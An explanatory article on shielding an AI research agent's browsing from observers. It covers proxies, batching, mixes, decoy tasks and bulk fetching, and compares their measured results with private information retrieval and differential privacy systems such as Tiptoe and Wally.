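Refusals are probably the bigger drawback. Fayolle and colleagues found that one of Cloudflare's free bot filters let through simple scripts that identified themselves as scripts. The scripts ran on a university connection, and the researchers concluded that the filter blocks only traffic from known data centres. The same filter stopped Browser Use in its stealth mode. The reputation service classed 98% of Browser Use's addresses as data-centre addresses and flagged the same share for abuse. A local agent on a home connection already has a good address. Commercial VPNs mostly use data-centre addresses and Tor publishes a list of its exits, so users of either should expect more puzzles and failed tasks.

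Sites can also estimate the user's location from the IP address. A clinic finder that does this would offer American clinics to an agent behind an American residential proxy, and a shop might show prices in dollars. The agent can fix this by typing "Leeds" into the search, as it does in the IVF example, but that gives the search provider a more precise location than an IP address would. By default, Private Relay chooses an exit address in the user's general region, which keeps local results roughly right but gives up some anonymity.

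Finally, the user has to judge a company that may be harder to judge than the access provider. Residential proxy companies are the hardest. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports that five brands, including 922Proxy and Luna Proxy, use the same network operator for their servers. The data company IPinfo considers this a strong sign that all five brands are run by the same people. A user who split an agent's traffic between two of these brands so that neither would see the whole task might have given all of it to the same people.

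## Batching, decoys and fetching more than the task needs

A proxy changes who receives an agent's requests but leaves the requests as they were. An agent can also change the requests themselves, and four methods do this:

- **Batching:** the agent collects several requests and sends them together in random order, which blurs their timing and order.
- **Mixing:** an intermediary shuffles the requests of many users before passing them on, which blurs who sent which.
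- **Decoys:** the agent adds requests or whole tasks that the user doesn't need, which blurs what the user wants.
- **Bulk fetching:** the agent downloads everything a page offers and chooses among the local copies, which blurs the choice.

### Batching

Suppose an agent needs ten pages from one site. It could open them in about 3.6 million different orders, so opening them one at a time could reveal up to log₂ 3,600,000, or about 22 bits, through the order alone. Sending all ten requests at once in random order reduces this to zero, but the site still learns which ten pages the agent wanted.

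An agent can only batch requests that it has already decided to make. In the IVF example, the agent searches for age limits because of something it read on a clinic's price page, so it can't send the two requests together. The gaps between batches still show how many rounds of reading the task took.

Batching protects even less against a network operator, who can infer about as much from the site names without knowing when the agent visited them. For encrypted traffic between users and models, Pouryousef and colleagues argue that a defence has to reshape the whole pattern of sizes, timing, bursts and rates.

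### Mixing many users' requests

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes a mix, which stores incoming packets until its buffer is full, then shuffles them and sends them on. The anonymity set is the number of different users in the batch. The mix limits how many packets each user may add so that one user can't fill the buffer.

A per-user limit on packets in each batch matters for research agents, because an agent that sends 100 requests could otherwise fill a 100-packet buffer alone, leaving an anonymity set of one. With a limit of five, a full batch contains at least 20 users, but the agent then needs 20 batches to send everything.

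Mixing also protects users less than the size of the crowd suggests, because requests from one task share a topic. Suppose five agents each send 20 searches through the same mix. If the searches were unrelated, the chance of guessing which 20 came from one user would be less than one in a trillion. But a search provider that reads the 100 searches can sort them by topic into five groups, about IVF, a boiler, a visa, a used car and a holiday. It then has a one in five chance of guessing which group belongs to that user. The provider also knows that one of the five people is looking for IVF.

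Repeated use further reduces the number of people who could have sent a request. If the fertility searches come out of the mix on ten evenings, somebody who can also see who was connected can rule out everyone who was absent on any of those evenings. *Time will Tell* (2025) measured this effect on I2P, an anonymity network that can hide where a website is hosted. It compared when a hidden site was online with when each computer in the network was online. For one of the researchers' own test sites, the candidates fell to 57 computers by the ninth day and eight by the tenth. Another site took 26 days to reach eight. A person who runs an agent most evenings also leaves a pattern of presence and absence, though the study tested websites rather than agents.

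### One real task among several

If an agent runs five decoy tasks alongside the real one, and all six look equally likely, an observer has a one-in-six chance of guessing which is real. Each decoy has to be a whole task, because a single search for hiking boots among six searches about IVF would not hide the user's interest in IVF.

The six tasks must also be equally likely given everything else the observer knows. An access provider that knows a subscriber's age can discount a decoy about choosing a first school or a retirement home.

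Decoys that change from day to day fail to hide the real subject if it recurs. Suppose an agent runs one task about fertility and three decoys on Monday, and does the same on Tuesday with three new decoys. If it picks the decoys at random from 200 other subjects, the chance that no decoy subject appears on both days is more than 95%. Fertility is then the only subject that does, so an observer who had a one-in-four chance of guessing the real subject on Monday can be nearly certain of it on Tuesday. The agent could avoid this by inventing a few people and continuing their tasks from week to week, but it would have to keep running those extra tasks indefinitely.

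### TrackMeNot and its critics

The best-known decoy program, TrackMeNot, is much older than AI agents. This Firefox extension came out in August 2006, the month AOL published its customers' searches. Its creators, Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), reported more than 350,000 downloads within about two years.

TrackMeNot starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It sends random ones to a search engine, by default ten an hour, and gradually replaces them with phrases from the results. It can also send a burst of decoys just after a real search, click on results (but not advertisements) and copy the headers of the user's browser. Soon after its release, the security writer Bruce Schneier warned that the program might search for something like HIV or bombings and leave that on the user's record. Its developers replied that users could choose the news feeds.

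In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot against a search engine that already had a record of the user's searches. They took 60 people from the AOL data, trained ordinary classifiers on two months of each person's searches, and mixed the third month's searches with TrackMeNot's decoys. The classifiers recognised 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. At those rates, on a day with ten real searches and 240 decoys, a search engine would find about five of the real ones, and about 99% of the searches it labelled real would be real. Results varied widely between users. The classifiers recognised all of some users' searches and fewer than 10% of others'.

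A search engine can pick out some of a user's real queries without the earlier record. Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, grouped queries by meaning and labelled the largest group as the user's. They had only three users. On two sets of about 100 queries, each from a single day, every query they labelled was real, but the method found only 15% and 25% of the real queries. On a set of 600 queries spanning several days, only one in eight of its labels was correct, because TrackMeNot's own phrases had begun to form groups.

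An agent would be easier to catch this way than those three people, because it may send half a dozen searches about IVF within a few minutes. Random phrases sent in that time would not form a similar group.

*TrackMeNot* (2011), a later description of the program, says that the first versions were fairly simple and gave no strong guarantee. Other decoy tools had similar problems, and *OB-PWS* found vulnerabilities in the six designs it analysed.

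Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, examined what any such tool could achieve against an attacker who knows how it works and what the user usually searches for. They proved that there is a trade-off between hiding the topic of a query and hiding the exact query from somebody who later learns the topic. A simple case with a real query among twelve equally plausible ones shows why:

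| How the twelve queries are spread | Chance of guessing the topic | Chance of guessing the query once the topic is known |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve topics, one query each | 1 in 12 | Certain |
| Three topics, four queries each | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| One topic, twelve queries | Certain | 1 in 12 |

The IVF user needs queries on many topics to hide an interest in IVF. If everyone knows a bank is studying supermarkets, it needs queries about many supermarkets to hide which one it is interested in.

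The proof covers one query at a time. Houssiau and colleagues note that an attacker could do better by using the connections between successive queries, or the user's clicks, and an agent produces plenty of both. They also object to the argument that imperfect decoys are better than none, because search engines keep their logs and an attack invented later will also work on today's searches.

### Decoy tasks for research agents

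Jeong and colleagues took the idea from TrackMeNot but made each decoy a complete task. A language model writes decoy prompts in the same general area as the real one, and the agent runs the real and decoy prompts at the same time. If a user wants to help a friend with depression, a decoy might ask for a comparison of yoga and meditation for better sleep. The user receives only the answer to the real prompt.

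They then repeated their attack, in which a language model reconstructs the prompt from the sites' names. In the main version, they scattered the real task's sites among the decoys' sites but kept them in their original order. In the other, they shuffled all the sites, which they expected to give stronger protection.

| Defence | Function | Source type | Meaning | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
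| None | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.415 |
| One decoy | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.190 |
| Three decoys | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.210 |
| Five decoys | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 | 0.175 |
| One decoy, all shuffled | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.510 | 0.285 |
| Three decoys, all shuffled | 0.685 | 0.645 | 0.455 | 0.235 |
| Five decoys, all shuffled | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.465 | 0.220 |

The first decoy caused most of the drop in the function score. Four more lowered it by only another 0.045, which is within the noise of a test on 20 prompts. The attack scored 0.345 when the observer saw only one or two sites. If a blind guess scores up to that much, five decoys removed about half of the attack's gain over guessing.

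Jeong and colleagues say that their defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. That matches the average fall across their six measures with five decoys, so a reduction of that size seems to require running six tasks instead of one. The score for whether two prompts describe the same task fell by 58%, which raised the average, while the other five measures fell by 20 to 27%.

Shuffling helped the attacker on every measure and at every number of decoys. Jeong and colleagues don't explain why. It makes sense that shuffling wouldn't protect users, since a dehumidifier shop suggests dehumidifiers wherever it appears in the list. It's less clear why shuffling would help the attacker, and with so few prompts the cause may be the order the unshuffled lists happened to be in.

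The more serious gap is that the attacker didn't know about the decoys. The model still had instructions to write the single prompt that best explained the whole list. An informed attacker would ask it to sort the sites into groups and write a prompt for each. With one decoy, an attacker who did this perfectly and then picked one of the two prompts at random would average about (0.770 + 0.345) / 2 = 0.56, slightly below the uninformed attacker's 0.610, so knowing about the decoys would not improve the average score. But the informed attacker would have both prompts, one of them nearly as good as if there had been no defence, and might need only one outside fact to choose between them.

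To counter profiling over a week, the defence bases its decoys on invented people. It keeps a running guess at the user's traits, based on keywords, and picks a persona who differs on points such as religion or politics. Median profiling accuracy fell by 24.3% for occupational traits, from 0.898 to 0.679. It fell by 8.1% for demographic traits and 4.2% for psychographic ones, and did not fall for behavioural ones.

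The zero probably means that the attack never inferred behavioural traits from the traffic. If a model guesses somebody's mannerisms without evidence, false evidence won't lower its score. The 24.3% is less reliable than it looks, because elsewhere Jeong and colleagues give a median of 0.90 for demographic traits and 0.53 for occupational ones, so they may have swapped two labels.

### Visiting fewer sites

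Jeong and colleagues also tested the opposite approach. If the extra sites add little to the answer, an agent can leave them out. A language model graded the finished reports by how much they would help a reader, and the grades hardly depended on the number of sites:

| Share of the sites | Report quality | Function score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.55 | 0.770 |
| 20% | 8.60 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 8.54 | 0.610 |
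| 5% | 8.32 | 0.530 |
| 2% | 7.65 | 0.345 |

GPT Researcher visited about 70 sites per question in this test. Cutting that to a tenth, about seven sites, gave an equally good report and lowered the function score exactly as much as adding one decoy, which would have roughly doubled the number of sites.

The comparison probably understates how much the smaller trace would reveal. Jeong and colleagues describe the shares as levels of visibility and don't say how they chose which sites to keep. An agent that could visit only seven sites would presumably pick the most relevant, and those are likely to be the most revealing. The quality of the report is also uncertain, since a model grading a fluent report may not detect that it omits the cheapest clinic.

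Even a short trace can reveal the topic of a task. In the IVF example, the agent opens only four sites, but their names are enough to suggest fertility treatment. Jeong and colleagues suggest using large general sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit in such cases, or the model's own knowledge, but their experiment only reduced the number of sites. That advice would help someone learn how IVF works, but not find this month's prices.

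### Fetching everything and choosing locally

If a clinic publishes its success rates on four pages, one for each age group, an agent that opens only one page can reveal its user's age group. If the agent always downloads all four and reads one, the clinic learns nothing about the user's age, but the agent makes three requests that the task doesn't need.

Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, which Liang and colleagues proposed in November 2026 as an answer to their own planted-link attack, applies this to a whole task in three stages:

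1. When the agent opens a page, its software downloads everything the page links to, up to a fixed budget, whatever the user asked.
2. The agent reads and follows links within these stored copies, so its choices cause no requests.
3. When the agent needs something it hasn't stored, the software requests it together with independently chosen extras, in batches and in random order.

The method therefore combines bulk fetching with decoys and batching. Liang and colleagues ran their attack against it with the same four agents and three models as before:

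| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pages fetched | Model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions, no defence | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 6.5 | 224 s |
| Same, with the defence | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 27.9 | 285 s |
| iKAT user profiles, no defence | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 5.9 | 173 s |
| Same, with the defence | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 26.4 | 223 s |

The defence needs about 4.3 times as many page fetches and 1.3 times as much model time on the StackExchange questions, with similar increases on the profiles.

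The attacker still finds nearly all the true facts, but can no longer tell them from false ones. Each StackExchange question had up to five main concepts. For a question with five, an attacker with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.29 would get a list of about 16 concepts, of which four or five are right. On the profiles, recall rose because the extra requests touched almost every true fact about the user, along with many false ones.

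Whether this protects anyone depends on how well an attacker can tell which pages in the list the agent needed. Liang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence, and their attack still treated every request as a sign of what the agent needed. Their analysis suggests that a better attacker could find useful differences, since the pages the agent chose privately matched the user's real question much better than the bulk downloads did. The third stage is the obvious place to look for them, because the pages the agent really needs should fit together from one round to the next, unlike independently chosen extras.

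An attacker who controls a site could also exhaust the budget. If each page has four links and the site is four levels deep, downloading everything means 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pages. If the budget doesn't cover them all, the agent has to choose which pages to download, and the attacker can see which ones it requests.

The experiment used saved copies of web pages, so no site could refuse or slow down a request. On live sites, a logged-in agent can't safely follow every link, because some may sign the user out or cancel a subscription. The method also doesn't protect searches, since the search provider still receives the search terms.

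### What cryptography could guarantee

Private information retrieval is a family of methods for fetching one record from a database without the server learning which one. The simplest is to download the whole database. Versions that transfer less data use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To fetch the fourth of the clinic's four pages on success rates, the agent would send the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1, each encrypted. The clinic's server would multiply each page by its number and add up the results. The sum would be the fourth page, encrypted so that only the agent can read it.

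The guarantee is much stronger than that of decoys because it rests on encryption, not on how plausible the fakes are. But the server has to process every record each time, since skipping one would show that the agent didn't want it. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tiptoe, a private search system of this kind, needs about 17 MB of data per query to search 3.2 million entries. On 10,000 processor cores it answers 909 queries a second, or one query per 11 seconds of a single core's time. An agent that makes ten searches would transfer about 170 MB, and the web has far more than 3.2 million pages. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) also found that Tiptoe returned only about 28% of the ten best matches, against about 90% for the other schemes tested. But those schemes begin by encrypting the collection and uploading it, which suits a person's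 own files better than the public web.

Differential privacy accepts a small, measured leak in return for much less work. A system has this property if whatever an observer sees would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Formally, for any two sets of data X and X′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible observations,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ,

where M is the system, ε limits how much the observer can learn, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

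Wally, a search system that Asi and colleagues built at Apple, hides each query among real and fake requests from many users. The server sorts its entries into clusters by subject, and each client asks for the clusters nearest to its query. Clients add one or two fake requests for every real one, send them all at random moments within a fixed period, and route them through a service that strips their IP addresses. This reveals to the server only how many requests each cluster received. With 500,000 queries in a batch, a few fakes from each client add up to enough noise for everyone, whereas a single user would need many more. Wally's throughput was 7 to 29 times Tiptoe's.

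Asi and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and δ to about one in 67 million. Since e^0.1 is about 1.11, a server's 1% estimate of the chance that a user was asking about fertility could rise to only about 1.1%, setting aside the tiny δ. These guarantees weaken with use because, by the simplest rule, the ε values of separate batches add up. An agent whose ten searches each depend on the last needs ten batches, so the factor becomes e^1, or about 2.7. After 100 batches it is e^10, or about 22,000, and the guarantee offers practically no protection. Asi and colleagues had background jobs such as labelling photographs in mind for Wally, where waiting for the next batch does no harm.

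Both methods need the server's cooperation, which is the main obstacle on the open web. Every clinic, forum and search engine would have to install special software and pay for the extra computing, and those that earn money from knowing about their visitors would lose that income. Wally also needs an anonymising service that doesn't share records with the server.

If the server won't cooperate, protection has to come from the user's side. *Query Obfuscation for Information Retrieval through Differential Privacy* (2024) assumes this and changes the query before sending it, so the search engine answers a somewhat different question. A search service built for agents could more plausibly adopt a system like Wally, because it has many customers sending similar requests and could sell privacy as a feature.

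### The load on websites

Much of the burden of decoys and bulk fetching falls on websites. GPT Researcher opened about 146 pages per question in Jeong and colleagues' main test. The table is based on the assumptions that a decoy task opens as many pages as a real one and that the number of pages falls in proportion to the number of sites.

| Defence | Pages opened per question | Function score |
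|---|---|---|
| None | 146 | 0.770 |
| One decoy | 292 | 0.610 |
| Five decoys | 876 | 0.565 |
| A tenth of the sites | 15 | 0.610 |

Adding five decoys to each of a million daily questions would mean 730 million extra page loads. If every agent did this, five out of six tasks behind visits to a clinic's site would be fake. The clinic would pay to serve the fake visits, and its figures on what patients look for would become useless. TrackMeNot avoided advertisements so that its fake clicks wouldn't cost anyone money, and an agent that follows every link would need a similar rule.

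The extra traffic can also hurt the user. An agent that downloads a whole section of a site within seconds looks like a crawler copying its content, and sites already block such crawlers. If the clinic blocks the agent, the user can't get the price list they wanted.
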